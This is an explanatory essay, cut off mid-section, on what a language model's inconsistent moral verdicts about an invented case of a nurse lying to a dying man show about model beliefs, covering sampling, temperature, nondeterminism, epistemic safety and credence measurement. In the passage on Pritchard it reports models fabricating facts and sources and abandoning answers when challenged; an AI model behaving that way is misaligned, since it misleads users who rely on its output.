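# What inconsistent moral answers show about whether a language model holds moral beliefs

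## How one model comes to give opposite moral verdicts

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing one small step at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people ask them moral questions, such as whether it was wrong to read a partner's messages or whether a brother is owed an apology. A model may condemn an act in one conversation and excuse it in the next, although nobody has retrained it in between. Sometimes this happens after the user changes a few words of the question, but it can also happen when the wording is identical.

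Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about what such reversals show. The model may hold a moral belief that it could easily have got wrong. It may hold a degree of confidence, which the mixed answers reflect. Or it may hold no moral belief, or only part of one. The disagreement matters in practice because researchers already describe models in these terms. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) observe that scientists who test models often attribute degrees of confidence to them, and mean it literally. Keeling and Street add that if these attributions are baseless, conclusions about the models' honesty and understanding need to be re-examined.

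The puzzle is that a single trained model gives inconsistent moral answers. Two models with different training may disagree much as two people do, but that raises separate questions.

### An invented case

The following case and its figures are invented. A nurse is looking after a dying man whose son broke off contact years ago. She tells the man, falsely, that his son has forgiven him. A researcher describes the scene to a language model, asks "Was it wrong of the nurse to tell him this?", and allows only two replies, "wrong" and "not wrong". The researcher does this in 100 separate conversations. The model answers "wrong" 70 times and "not wrong" 30 times.

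The researcher then rewords the question to "Did the nurse do something wrong in telling him this?" and changes nothing else. In another 100 conversations, the model answers "wrong" 45 times and "not wrong" 55 times.

### From a prompt to a verdict

A model does not handle text as whole sentences. Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and the model's task is to estimate which token comes next. Its vocabulary of possible tokens is fixed and usually runs to tens or hundreds of thousands. For every one of them the model computes a score, called a logit. A higher logit means that the token is a likelier continuation of this particular text. Logits can be negative and need not add up to anything, so a further step converts them into probabilities. That step is the softmax function:

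$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, $p_i$ is its probability, and the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. $T$ is the temperature, which the user or the company running the model can set. The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum makes the values add up to 1.

Suppose, to simplify the nurse case, that each verdict is one token and we ignore all other tokens. Suppose also that the model gives "wrong" a logit of 2.0 and "not wrong" a logit of 1.15. With $T = 1$, the exponentials are about 7.39 and 3.16, so "wrong" has a probability of 7.39 / 10.55, or about 0.70, and "not wrong" has a probability of about 0.30.

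*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) starts from the premise that training leaves a model with fixed weights (the numbers that determine its computations), so in the ideal case the same input always yields the same probabilities for the next token. Chance enters at the next step, when a separate procedure called the decoder picks a token. In ordinary use, the computer generates a random number between 0 and 1. If the model gives "wrong" a probability of 0.70, the reply is "wrong" whenever that number is below 0.70. Each reply drawn this way is called a sample. A model that computes 0.70 every time should therefore answer "wrong" in about 70 of 100 samples.

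To produce a longer reply, the decoder adds the chosen token to the text, the model computes a new distribution for the longer text, and the decoder draws again. Keeling and Street illustrate this with the question of who directed *Fight Club*: the first draw may yield "David", and the next, with "David" now in the text, may yield "Fincher". Early draws therefore affect later ones. If a reply about the nurse opens with the dying man's comfort, the model computes its later probabilities from a text about comfort, and the verdict may well differ from that of a reply that opens with his right to the truth.

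This matters for models that write out reasoning before they answer, as most leading ones now do. The probability of a verdict is then a sum over all the chains of reasoning $r$ that the model might have written:

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_r P(r \mid \text{prompt}) \times P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{prompt}, r)$$

A model could be nearly certain of its verdict at the end of every chain of reasoning and still split 70 to 30 across conversations, because 70 percent of the chains lead to one verdict and 30 percent to the other. The reasoning is also generated text, and it usually varies because its tokens are sampled at random, just as the tokens of the verdict are. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, caution against picturing this variation as a network exploring random paths inside itself.

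### What temperature changes

Temperature divides the logits before the softmax function converts them into probabilities. A value below 1 widens the gaps between the logits, so the leading token gets a larger share of the probability and the samples vary less. A value above 1 narrows the gaps, and the samples vary more. In Hydari and Iqbal's example with four candidate tokens, the leading token's probability is 0.87 at a temperature of 0.5, 0.64 at 1, and 0.45 at 2. The undivided logits and the order of the tokens are the same at all three temperatures.

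The same arithmetic applies to the nurse example. If the researcher collected the invented figures at a temperature of 1, the expected share of "wrong" answers at other temperatures would be as follows.

| Temperature | First wording | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 40% |
| 1 | 70% | 45% |
| 2 | 60% | 47% |

The top row uses a different rule, because setting $T$ to zero in the formula would mean dividing by zero. Programs that offer a temperature of zero switch to greedy decoding, in which the decoder always takes the most probable token, so the model gives the same answer every time. The model still computes probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30, but the decoder discards the smaller one. A researcher who tested only at temperature zero would see the model condemn the nurse every time under one wording and clear her every time under the other, with no sign that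 either verdict was fairly close.

When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, greedy decoding produces a single chain of reasoning by picking the likeliest token at each step. That chain may not end in the verdict that most sampled chains reach, so a model that answers "wrong" in 70 samples out of 100 could answer "not wrong" at temperature zero.

Even at temperature zero, a model does not always produce identical text in practice. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, Horace He and colleagues asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different texts. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens; then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". The texts differed because servers process many users' requests together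 in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can produce a slightly different logit, which can change the chosen token when two are nearly tied. When the team rewrote the relevant routines so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 texts were identical. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a smaller demonstration with another model, Qwen3-8B. One prompt was run alone and then in four kinds of batch. Three of the batches gave the same text as the prompt run alone, and the fourth first differed at the 58th token.

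Rounding also affects ordinary sampling. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how rounding changes token probabilities and found the effect negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant between about 0.2 and 0.8. Both of the nurse figures fall in that range, so the statement that the model "computes 0.70 every time" is a slight simplification.

Outsiders often cannot inspect any of this directly. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, tells developers to remove the temperature setting and any request for token probabilities when the model reasons before answering. Developers cannot switch reasoning off in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that requests that set a temperature can fail on Claude Haiku 5.5, and Anthropic also rejects any non-default temperature on the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. To learn how the verdicts of models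 like these are distributed, a researcher has to ask the same question many times and count the answers.

Seventy out of 100 is compatible with an underlying probability anywhere from about 0.61 to 0.79, and 45 out of 100 with one from about 0.35 to 0.55. The difference between the two wordings is still too large to attribute to chance, because if both had the same underlying probability, a gap of 25 points or more would occur less than once in a thousand such experiments.

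### Resampling, rewording and changing the protocol

The hypothetical researcher has now seen opposite verdicts arise in two ways. One is variation from resampling. The prompt stayed the same throughout the first 100 conversations, so the 70 verdicts one way and the 30 the other were draws from the same distribution. They differed only because of random sampling and, to a small extent, the rounding just described. The other is variation from rewording. The distribution changed between the first hundred conversations and the second because the model received different tokens and computed different logits from them. This variation would remain even without any randomness, as the top row of the table shows.

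Verdicts can also shift when the case description and moral question stay word for word the same but the protocol, meaning the instructions and answer format, changes. The researcher might ask for an explanation before the verdict, offer a third option such as "it depends", or ask for free-form advice and sort the replies afterwards. Each change gives the model a different text to continue, and so a different distribution. The order of verdict and explanation can matter a good deal. If the verdict comes first, the model computes it directly from the case, whereas a verdict that follows an explanation depends on whichever explanation the decoder happened to draw.

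Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, measured the effects of resampling, rewording and protocol separately. They gave four models 2,939 personal disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly. To measure resampling, they ran each unaltered dispute three times. For rewording, they had another model make small edits, such as changing an irrelevant detail, retelling the story in the third person, or adding a line in which the narrator expresses self-doubt. For the protocol, they asked for the explanation before the verdict, moved the instructions to a separate message, or left the instructions out. Changing the protocol affected verdicts more than anything else they varied.

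The identical reruns provided a baseline, the rate at which a model's verdicts differ when the prompt stays the same. It ranged from 4 to 13 percent, depending on the model. Without this baseline, it is easy to mistake random variation for an effect of wording. In the nurse case, two answers to the first wording will disagree 42 percent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), while an answer to the first wording and an answer to the paraphrase will disagree 52 percent of the time. A researcher who collected only one answer to each version, over many cases like this one, would find that the verdicts differed in about half of them and might attribute all the disagreement to the paraphrase, although most of it would have occurred without any change in wording.

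The arithmetic cannot show whether the paraphrase meant the same thing as the original question. "Was it wrong of the nurse" and "did the nurse do something wrong" look equivalent, but a reader could take the second to mean "was any part of her conduct at fault", even if she was right on balance.

### Three readings of the figures

How the model produces opposite verdicts does not settle what, if anything, it believes about the nurse. The possible answers use three terms. To believe something is to take it to be true. A credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition, from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). A belief is safe if the believer formed it in a way that could not easily have led to a false belief.

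One reading is that the model holds an unsafe belief. When it answers "wrong", it believes on that occasion that the nurse acted wrongly. That belief may be true, but the same process produced the opposite verdict in 30 of 100 conversations, so the model could easily have believed something false.

Another reading is that the model has a credence of about 0.7 that the lie was wrong. This assumes that the share of "wrong" answers across samples matches the model's credence. If so, there are two possible explanations for the 45 out of 100: either the new wording changed the credence, or at least one of the two counts fails to measure it.

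On the remaining reading, the model has no belief about whether the nurse did wrong, or only an in-between one. Someone who believes she did wrong will tend to say so however the question is asked, and to reason and react accordingly. The model's tendencies fit that pattern only partly, if at all, so it may be false to say that it believes she did wrong, or neither "believes" nor "does not believe" may be quite right.

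## The view that the model holds an unsafe belief

People often hold true beliefs that they could easily have got wrong. For example, a driver might look at a fuel gauge that is stuck at halfway and conclude that the tank is half full. The tank happens to be half full, but the driver would have concluded the same if it were almost empty, so the belief is true by luck. Most people would say that the driver doesn't know how much fuel there is, but few would deny that the driver has a belief about it.

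A similar account of the nurse case starts by treating each verdict as the expression of a belief. The best reason to do so is that the verdict stays in the text and affects what the model writes next. If the model has replied "wrong" and the user then asks whether the nurse should confess to the son, the answer will probably fit that verdict. For the length of that conversation, the verdict functions in some of the ways a belief does in a person, as does the opposite verdict in the conversations that began with "not wrong".

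Suppose the nurse did act wrongly. The model then arrived at a true belief in 70 conversations and a false one in 30, and the two groups differ by little more than a random number. If another draw would have reversed a true belief, that belief is true by luck. This account explains the reversals without denying that the model has beliefs. The reversals count against the model's knowing that the nurse acted wrongly, just as the stuck needle counts against the driver's knowing about the fuel.

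### Three definitions of safety

The missing property is safety. Dani Rabinowitz's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, an entry in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, names Ernest Sosa, Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard as its foremost defenders. All three have held that knowledge requires safety. They use possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have gone, to explain what could "easily" have happened. A world is close, or nearby, if it differs only slightly from the actual one.

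Sosa's version is a conditional: if the person were to believe $p$, then $p$ would be true.

$$B(p) \;\Box\!\!\rightarrow\; p$$

Sosa takes this conditional to hold when the person believes $p$ truly, and $p$ is also true in every close world where the person believes it by the same method. Williamson says that someone who knows could not easily have been wrong in a similar case. He too allows no false belief in any close world, but he thinks we already use our sense of who knows what to judge which cases are similar enough, so nobody could apply his condition mechanically to a table of verdicts. Pritchard's condition is more lenient. It requires the belief to be true in all of the very closest worlds where the person forms it in the same way, but only in most of the other nearby ones.

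Some philosophers deny that knowledge requires safety. Ram Neta and Guy Rohrbaugh imagine someone drinking pure water next to a lottery winner who would have slipped a tasteless toxin into the glass if she had lost. They think the drinker knows the water is pure, although the drinker could easily have been drinking the toxin and believing the same thing. Pritchard's *In defence of modest anti-luck epistemology* (2012) replies that the drinker does not know this. Sosa has since replaced a simple safety condition with an account of knowledge based on intellectual virtues.

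### Why moral truths cause trouble

Many philosophers hold that two situations alike in every non-moral respect must also be alike morally. If they are right, and if a nurse who tells this lie in exactly these circumstances acts wrongly, then she acts wrongly in every possible world where the circumstances arise. The moral claim is then a necessary truth, like 2 + 2 = 4. Because it is true in every world, the model cannot believe it and be mistaken in any close world, so Sosa's conditional holds automatically. Even a model that answered "wrong" only once in 100 samples would hold a safe belief on that one occasion.

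Denying that moral truths are necessary does not help much. In *Global Safety* (2019), Hirvelä borrows a case in which a colour-blind man, Fred, looks at a frog and believes that it is green. Every frog that could easily have been there is green, so his belief is true in all nearby worlds, although he cannot tell one colour from another. The nurse case has the same structure, because the researcher's description fixes the facts across nearby worlds.

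The standard repair is to count a belief as safe only if the same way of forming beliefs could not easily have produced a false belief, whether in the same proposition or a different one. Pritchard imagines someone who decides the answers to sums by flipping a coin and so comes to believe that 2 + 2 = 4. That belief could not have been false, but the coin could easily have led her to believe that 2 + 2 = 5. Hirvelä gives a similar example of a broken calculator that generates answers at random and happens to display 12 × 13 = 156.

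In 30 of 100 conversations with the same prompt, the model concluded that the nurse did not act wrongly. That is a different proposition from "the nurse acted wrongly", and we are supposing that it is false, so the model's true verdicts in the other 70 conversations were unsafe.

### What counts as the same method

This conclusion depends on how we describe the method, and philosophers don't agree on how to do that. Suppose a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and in one conversation the reasoning focuses on the dying man's right to the truth and ends in "wrong". If the method is answering after this particular piece of reasoning, the model might reach the same verdict nearly every time, and the belief would be safe. But if the method is answering the prompt, which includes producing the reasoning, it leads to error in 30 conversations out of 100.

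Pritchard has sometimes favoured a narrow description. Hirvelä quotes his remarks on a man who reads the time from a very reliable clock that could easily have been malfunctioning. Because the clock was working, Pritchard counts only the worlds in which the man consults a working clock. Hirvelä objects with a case in which Tom picks a thermometer at random from a box where all but one are broken. Tom happens to pick the working one and reads his temperature correctly. His belief is safe if we hold the working thermometer fixed, yet he could very easily have picked another and been wrong.

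Sampled reasoning is more like the box case than the clock case. The decoder draws the reasoning at random while answering, much as Tom draws a thermometer, so it would be odd to leave that step out of the method. If the method includes the random draw, the verdict is unsafe.

A description of the method can also be too broad. If the method is described as "putting moral questions to a language model", then a mistake about a landlord's duties would make the belief about the nurse unsafe, even if the model never changed its answer about her. Hirvelä warns that broad descriptions lead to scepticism, because almost any method goes wrong somewhere. Williamson tries to limit this problem by counting only errors about propositions close to the one believed. Hirvelä replies that on one natural reading of "close", a necessary falsehood is never close to a necessary truth, which brings back the original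 difficulty. He instead proposes counting the false beliefs that a person could easily have reached in the same inquiry.

Two opposite answers to the same question about the same nurse plainly belong to the same inquiry, so the theory is easier to defend in this case than in general. The repair is still disputed. *Pritchard's Epistemology and Necessary Truths* (2024) argues that Pritchard's version still fails for necessary truths, and that his further requirement of intellectual ability does not fix it.

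### Whether another draw is a close possibility

The argument also assumes that a world in which the decoder draws a different random number is close to ours. Pritchard's treatment of lotteries supports this. In his example, Lottie and Luttie have both lost a lottery with odds of a million to one. Lottie has not heard the result but believes she lost, because the odds were so long. Luttie read the result in a reliable newspaper. A misprint is more likely than a winning ticket, yet Luttie seems to know that she lost and Lottie does not. Pritchard's explanation is that Lottie would have been wrong if a few coloured balls had fallen differently, whereas Luttie would have been wrong only if several careful people at the newspaper had all missed the same mistake. The decoder drawing a different number seems very similar to the balls falling differently.

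One might object that computers do not really draw at random. Beckers, in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026), distinguishes two ways of understanding claims about what a model might have answered. On the literal reading, a fixed procedure produces the "random" number from a seed, which is set by some incidental fact such as the time the program ran, and the same seed always gives the same number. On the idealised reading, the draw is truly random. Beckers prefers the idealised reading because on the literal one, the most likely answer to a different prompt could depend on when somebody ran the model, which has no bearing on what people want to learn about it.

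In Beckers's theory, if the prompt stays the same, so does the answer that the model actually gave, because the outcome of the process in the actual world is already known. His rule of drawing a fresh answer applies only to changed prompts. So the theory does not imply that, on the idealised reading, the model might have answered "not wrong" to the same prompt with a probability of 0.30.

Safety theorists need not follow him here. They ask how easily things could have gone otherwise, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Hawthorne pointed out that closeness in this sense differs from the similarity used to assess ordinary "what if" claims. Worlds with a somewhat different past can still count as close. Williamson makes a related point about determinism with the example of a ball balanced on the tip of a cone. The ball is not safe from falling, even if the laws of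 nature determine that it will stay up, because the conditions at that moment could easily have been slightly different. Likewise, a seed taken from the clock could have been different if the researcher had pressed the key a moment later. Rabinowitz objects in the encyclopedia entry that in a deterministic world any such change would require a different beginning of the universe, which may leave nothing else the same. This is a problem for safety in general, including in the case of the lottery balls.

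When the prompt changes, Beckers's two readings give different probabilities. Suppose the model has just answered "wrong" to the first wording, and we want the probability that the paraphrase would have reversed the verdict. On the idealised reading, the first answer is irrelevant and the probability is 0.55. On the literal reading, we keep the same random number, which must have been below 0.70 because the model answered "wrong". The paraphrase produces "not wrong" only if that number is 0.45 or more, so the probability is 0.25 / 0.70, or about 0.36.

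A fixed seed or a temperature of zero prevents the model from sampling a different answer to the same wording, unless the researcher could easily have chosen other settings. The verdict on the first wording would then be safe from resampling, but still vulnerable to a paraphrase that asks the same question.

### An unsafe source without beliefs

Pritchard (2026) has himself applied safety to language models in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*. He thinks that these systems are unsafe sources of information, which is close to the conclusion reached so far. The large difference is that he thinks they have no beliefs.

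The paper distinguishes trust in a person from trust in an object. Pritchard argues that an informant deserves the kind of trust we give to people only if she presents what she believes to be true. He borrows the philosopher Jennifer Lackey's example of a creationist who teaches evolution well because her job requires it. Her pupils can rely on what she tells them, but they would feel betrayed if they learned that she believed none of it. In his view, generative AI cannot meet even this minimal condition, because it has learned to mimic human reasoning without understanding the language it produces, and so can neither believe nor disbelieve its own output. He likens it to a thermometer. He leaves open whether later kinds of AI might have beliefs, but doubts that agents built on generative models will.

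The remaining kind of trust is the trust we place in objects, which Pritchard says requires safety. He distinguishes safety from high probability. A parachute that opens 99 percent of the time is statistically reliable, but it may have a design flaw that makes it nearly fail on every jump. If so, nobody should trust it, because it could easily fail to open. He says parachutes carry a reserve because two chutes could not easily both fail. Williamson (2009), in *Probability and Danger*, likewise describes safety as modal, meaning that it concerns what could easily happen and not how probable it is.

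Pritchard then argues that generative AI's errors are close possibilities, even if they are rare. He gives three kinds of evidence. Models fabricate facts and even sources. They usually withdraw a false statement as soon as a user challenges it, which suggests to him that they were neither honestly confused nor lying. Changing an image in a way no human eye could detect can turn a model's accurate description into a wildly wrong one. He concludes that the systems show "epistemic indifference", a phrase he takes from Johan Fredrikzon. By this he means that they produce true answers by default because their training rewarded imitating experts, but truth does not govern their output.

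If a model changes its answer when challenged, the answer was not firm, but this does not show how easily the error arose. The images are better evidence because an irrelevant change reverses the output, though researchers usually have to search for such images and ordinary use may rarely produce them. Repeated sampling would have given Pritchard better evidence than either, since in the nurse case the error occurs 30 times in 100 with no change to the input.

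Pritchard's conclusion also covers generative AI as a whole, which raises the question of how broadly to describe the method. Suppose a model gives the same true verdict in 10,000 samples and under every rewording anyone tries. Pritchard could call that verdict unsafe only by counting the model's errors about other matters, or by pointing out that softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so there was always some chance of sampling the false verdict. Lottie's belief is unsafe at odds of a million to one, and a token whose logit is 14 below that of the most likely token has roughly those odds. By that standard, almost nothing a model samples is safe, including its answer to 2 + 2.

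According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Williamson answers this kind of worry by allowing that a world may be distant because an event in it goes against a strong trend, even if the event had some chance of happening. For example, we know that a monkey at a keyboard will not type out *War and Peace*. A safety theorist could likewise count a world in which the model produces a one-in-a-million token as distant, but would then have to explain why a winning lottery ticket is different. This difficulty does not arise for a verdict that the model reverses in 30 percent of samples, because the error does not go against a strong trend.

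Pritchard's paper therefore supports the claim that the model is an unsafe source. A person who reads "wrong" on the screen and believes it for no other reason has an unsafe belief about the nurse. This does not show whether the model has one too, since a faulty thermometer is also an unsafe source and has no beliefs. To argue that the model itself holds an unsafe belief, one must defend the inference from verdict to belief, which Pritchard rejects. The reversals do not support that inference, because we would expect them from either an unsafe believer or an unsafe instrument.

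### Taking a vote

If the trouble lies in the draw, one remedy is to draw many times and keep the commoner verdict. Suppose again that "wrong" is correct and that each sample has a 0.70 chance of giving it. The probability that a majority of 25 independent samples is right is

$$\sum_{k=13}^{25} \binom{25}{k}\, 0.7^{k}\, 0.3^{25-k} \approx 0.98$$

A single sample errs 30 percent of the time, and the majority vote errs about 2 percent. The paraphrase gives a very different result. The following table shows the chance that the majority verdict is "wrong".

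| Samples | First wording | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 45% |
| 5 | 84% | 41% |
| 25 | 98% | 31% |
| 101 | Over 99.9% | 16% |

Voting amplifies whichever verdict the model already favours. Under the paraphrase it favours the false one, and more samples make the outcome worse.

Hirvelä counts two methods as the same only if they are equally reliable, so on his account the vote is a different method from taking a single sample. The errors of single samples therefore do not automatically count against the vote. But if safety is not a matter of probability, the drop from 30 percent to 2 percent does not settle whether the vote is a safer method under the first wording.

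Pritchard does not discuss voting, and his examples support different conclusions about whether a majority vote is safe. The reserve parachute suggests that it is. A typical result is 17 or 18 votes for "wrong" out of 25, so at least five draws would have had to come out differently to reverse it, much as several people at the newspaper would have had to make a mistake. The lottery counts against this, because a winning ticket also requires several balls to fall the right way, and Pritchard still regards a win as a close possibility. The newspaper's editors also look for one another's mistakes, and a reserve parachute opens because the main one has failed, whereas none of the 25 samples is used to check another.

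A clear majority seems to make the result safer against chance in the draws, and the researcher can see from the count whether there was one. About 3 percent of votes would come out 13 to 12 in favour of "wrong", and those verdicts are fragile in Pritchard's sense, since one different draw would have reversed them. A verdict of 20 to 5 is much harder to reverse by redrawing.

Pritchard would probably still refuse to call it trustworthy. He allows that people can gain knowledge with the help of generative AI if they add "independent epistemic support", for example by checking what it tells them. The 25 samples are statistically independent, but they all come from one model and one prompt. If the model's probabilities favor the wrong answer, that error affects every sample, as the paraphrase column shows. The vote also takes place outside any single conversation. A researcher or a program counts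 the replies, so the safer belief, if there is one, belongs first to whoever accepts the count.

### When reversals are not evidence of error

Opposite verdicts prove that at least one is false only if they answer the same question and that question has one right answer. Even with an identical prompt, "wrong" may mean wrong on balance in one sample's reasoning and wrong in some respect in another's, so both verdicts could be true. Both could also be true if moral truth is relative to a standard and the two replies are based on different standards. And if the nurse's lie is a borderline case, there may be no fact that makes either verdict false.

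Consistent answers can still be false. If the nurse acted wrongly, a model that answers "not wrong" in all 100 conversations is mistaken in all of them, and no false belief is safe. Even answers that are consistently true may fall short of knowledge. Pritchard describes a man, René, who forecasts the weather by flipping a coin while a helpful demon makes the weather match whatever he predicts. René's beliefs could not easily be false, but his abilities play no part in making them true. A model that called every lie wrong, regardless of the circumstances, might be in a similar position if its users happened to ask only about lies that were wrong. Its verdicts would be consistent and true, but they would not show that it understood what made those lies wrong.

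The account also assumes that there are moral truths. If every claim that an act is wrong is false, as some philosophers hold, then the model's belief is never true when it condemns the nurse, so there is no luckily true belief to explain. Others hold that moral sentences express attitudes and are neither true nor false. Hawthorne has suggested that believing something with no truth value should count as a failed attempt at a true belief. If so, all 100 verdicts about the nurse are failures, and would be even if the model had given the same verdict every time.

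## The view that the spread of answers is a degree of confidence

Someone who is 70 percent sure that it will rain tomorrow may say "rain" on some occasions and "no rain" on others if those are the only answers allowed, even though her opinion stays the same. Similarly, the model may have a steady credence of about 0.7 that the nurse acted wrongly. Each reply has to be a flat verdict, so that credence would show up as 70 verdicts that the nurse acted wrongly and 30 that the nurse did not.

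The main attraction of this reading is that it identifies the model's attitude with the probability of 0.70, which stayed the same, apart from rounding, in all 100 conversations. On the unsafe-belief view, by contrast, the model's beliefs changed with a random number. A credence of 0.7 also seems a sensible attitude to a kind lie told to a dying man.

One experimental result also fits this reading. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva drew 15 samples for each of 200 disputes and found that edits to the story changed the verdict more often when the samples were more divided. The correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.49, depending on the model. We would expect the same of a person who is nearly undecided, since a small change could alter their verdict. But this support is fairly weak, because a small change in the logits reverses more verdicts when the probabilities are close to even, whatever those probabilities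 represent.

### What a moral credence is

A moral credence is a credence in a moral proposition, such as "the nurse acted wrongly". Philosophers who study moral uncertainty often start one step further back, with credences in whole ethical theories. *Accounting for Context* (2026), which concerns how an AI system should weigh such theories, uses a function that gives each theory a credence and makes the credences add up to 1. One of its examples gives 0.6 to one theory and 0.4 to another. If each theory either condemns the nurse or clears her, the credence that she acted wrongly is the total for the theories that condemn her:

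$$c(\text{wrong}) = \sum_{t \text{ condemns}} c(t)$$

If someone had a credence of 0.7 in a theory that forbids all lies and 0.3 in a theory that permits lies that do only good, they would therefore have a credence of 0.7 that the nurse did wrong.

Being 70 percent confident that a lie was wrong is different from thinking it was a minor wrong. The uncertain person has a reason to keep thinking, because the lie may have been a serious betrayal or entirely innocent. A colleague who is certain that it was a minor fault, about as bad as arriving late for a shift, has no doubt to resolve and should say "wrong" every time if asked to choose between "wrong" and "not wrong". A model might nevertheless give mixed verdicts on minor faults, perhaps because people write about them in mixed terms, so the split alone does not show whether the model is uncertain or judges the fault to be minor.

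A credence also differs from a forecast of what other people would say. A pollster can predict that 70 percent of the public will condemn the nurse and still be certain that the nurse did nothing wrong. A language model's probabilities may well be forecasts of this kind, because models learn by predicting text that people wrote. If 70 percent of writers would condemn the nurse, a good predictor of their text would give "wrong" a probability of 0.70 whether or not it had a view of its own.

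Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) collected 1,618 real dilemmas, each with a distribution of human judgments, and compared these distributions with the ones models produced. The models matched people where people largely agreed, but matched them much less well where people were divided. The spread of a model's answers is therefore a poor forecast of how people divide in the cases where a forecast would be most useful. It could still be a forecast rather than a degree of confidence, since forecasts can be inaccurate.

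### Three ways to measure a credence

Keeling and Street examine whether scientists can measure credences in language models. They use "credence" to mean a mental state of the same kind that people have, which helps to cause behaviour. They set aside the sense economists sometimes use, in which a credence is a number calculated from a person's choices, with no claim about what goes on inside the person.

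Keeling and Street think it plausible that models have credences, but find the evidence inconclusive. The best evidence comes from probes, small networks that researchers train on a model's internal activity. Probes can predict better than chance whether a statement the model is processing is true. But they argue that a probe could do the same if the model had desires that happened to correlate with the truth. And even a belief-like record of what is true need not come in degrees.

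Supposing that models do have credences, scientists try to measure them in three ways:

- **Stated confidence.** The researcher asks the model how confident it is that the nurse acted wrongly, and it replies "70%".
- **Repeated sampling.** The researcher asks for a verdict many times and takes the share of "wrong" answers.
- **Token probabilities.** The researcher reads off the probability that the model gives to the token "wrong".

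Keeling and Street object to stated confidence because the decoder draws the number at random, like any other text. A model with a credence of 0.7 might report 70% in one conversation and 85% in the next, so no single report is reliable. They allow that many reports clustered around one figure could be informative, as they would be from a person. When they discuss whether credences exist, they raise the deeper worry that models learn to imitate human language by means quite unlike human thought. A model could therefore write "70%" because people write such things, without having any confidence to report.

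The trouble with token probabilities is that they belong to pieces of text, whereas credences belong to propositions. Suppose the researcher lets the model answer the question about the nurse freely, and it gives "wrong" a probability of 0.56, "not wrong" 0.24, "probably" 0.12 and "perhaps" 0.08. One could ignore the last two and rescale the others:

$$c(\text{wrong}) = \frac{0.56}{0.56 + 0.24} = 0.70$$

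Keeling and Street consider a version of this method that includes synonyms of each answer, and they reject it. A researcher can reasonably ignore an irrelevant token such as "triangle", but "probably" and "perhaps" also express attitudes to the proposition. There is no obvious way to combine a 0.12 probability of saying "probably" with a 0.56 probability of saying "wrong", since each reply already expresses a degree of confidence. Allowing only two replies hides the hedges but does not solve this problem.

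Repeated sampling comes off best in their paper. But it has difficulties of its own, starting with temperature.

### Temperature and the missing mechanism

With the logits from the nurse case, the odds of "wrong" against "not wrong" at a temperature of $T$ are

$$\frac{p_{\text{wrong}}}{p_{\text{not wrong}}} = e^{(2.0-1.15)/T} \approx \left(\frac{7}{3}\right)^{1/T}$$

The model answered "wrong" 60 percent of the time at a temperature of 2 and 84 percent of the time at 0.5. At 0.2, the odds from temperature 1 are raised to the fifth power, which makes them about 69 to 1, and the share reaches 99 percent. If the share of answers were the model's credence, an engineer could make the model almost certain that the nurse did wrong by lowering the temperature, a setting outside the model.

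Keeling and Street conclude that the share at an arbitrary temperature cannot be trusted, because a credence would have to be encoded in the model's weights. They propose a temperature of 1, the value normally used in training, because the probabilities at that setting are the estimates the model arrived at by trial and error. They also propose sampling from the full range of tokens. Many systems use top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens, just enough for their combined probability to exceed a limit $p$. With a limit of 0.6, "wrong" would exceed the limit by itself, and the model would condemn the nurse every time. Setting $p$ to 1 removes the restriction.

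These settings remove two distortions, but Keeling and Street say we still lack a mechanism that would make the model's credences show up in the distribution of its answers. Without one, we have no positive reason to treat the undistorted share as a credence. For example, a model asked to name a colour for a front door may say "blue" in 70 samples out of 100, but we wouldn't infer that it is 70 percent confident of anything.

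The way models learn suggests part of a mechanism. In basic training, the penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If "wrong" comes next in a fraction $q$ of similar texts and the model gives it a probability of $p$, the average penalty is

$$-q \ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p)$$

This is lowest when $p = q$, so training pushes the probabilities at a temperature of 1 towards the actual frequencies in text. To treat these probabilities as a credence about the nurse, one would have to show that the model predicts what people write about her by using its own estimate of whether she did wrong.

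Chatbots go through further training that rewards some answers over others, and this can change the spread of their answers. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a model on moral dilemmas from classic novels by having it judge pairs of its own arguments. After training, reordering the material affected its verdicts less, but they conclude that this consistency can be trained without improving the moral judgment it is supposed to indicate. A narrower spread may still be greater confidence, since confidence can be unjustified. But there is less reason to treat a temperature of 1 as special if the probabilities at that setting are no longer simply the model's best predictions of text.

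### Sampling faithfulness and its tests

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, state the missing link as an explicit assumption. They write $c$ for the model's credence that an answer is correct, and $g$ for the probability that the model gives that answer when someone samples from it. They group together all wordings of a question that mean the same, and likewise all wordings of an answer. Sampling faithfulness is then the assumption that, at the temperature of the experiment,

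$$g([x], [y]) = c([x], [y])$$

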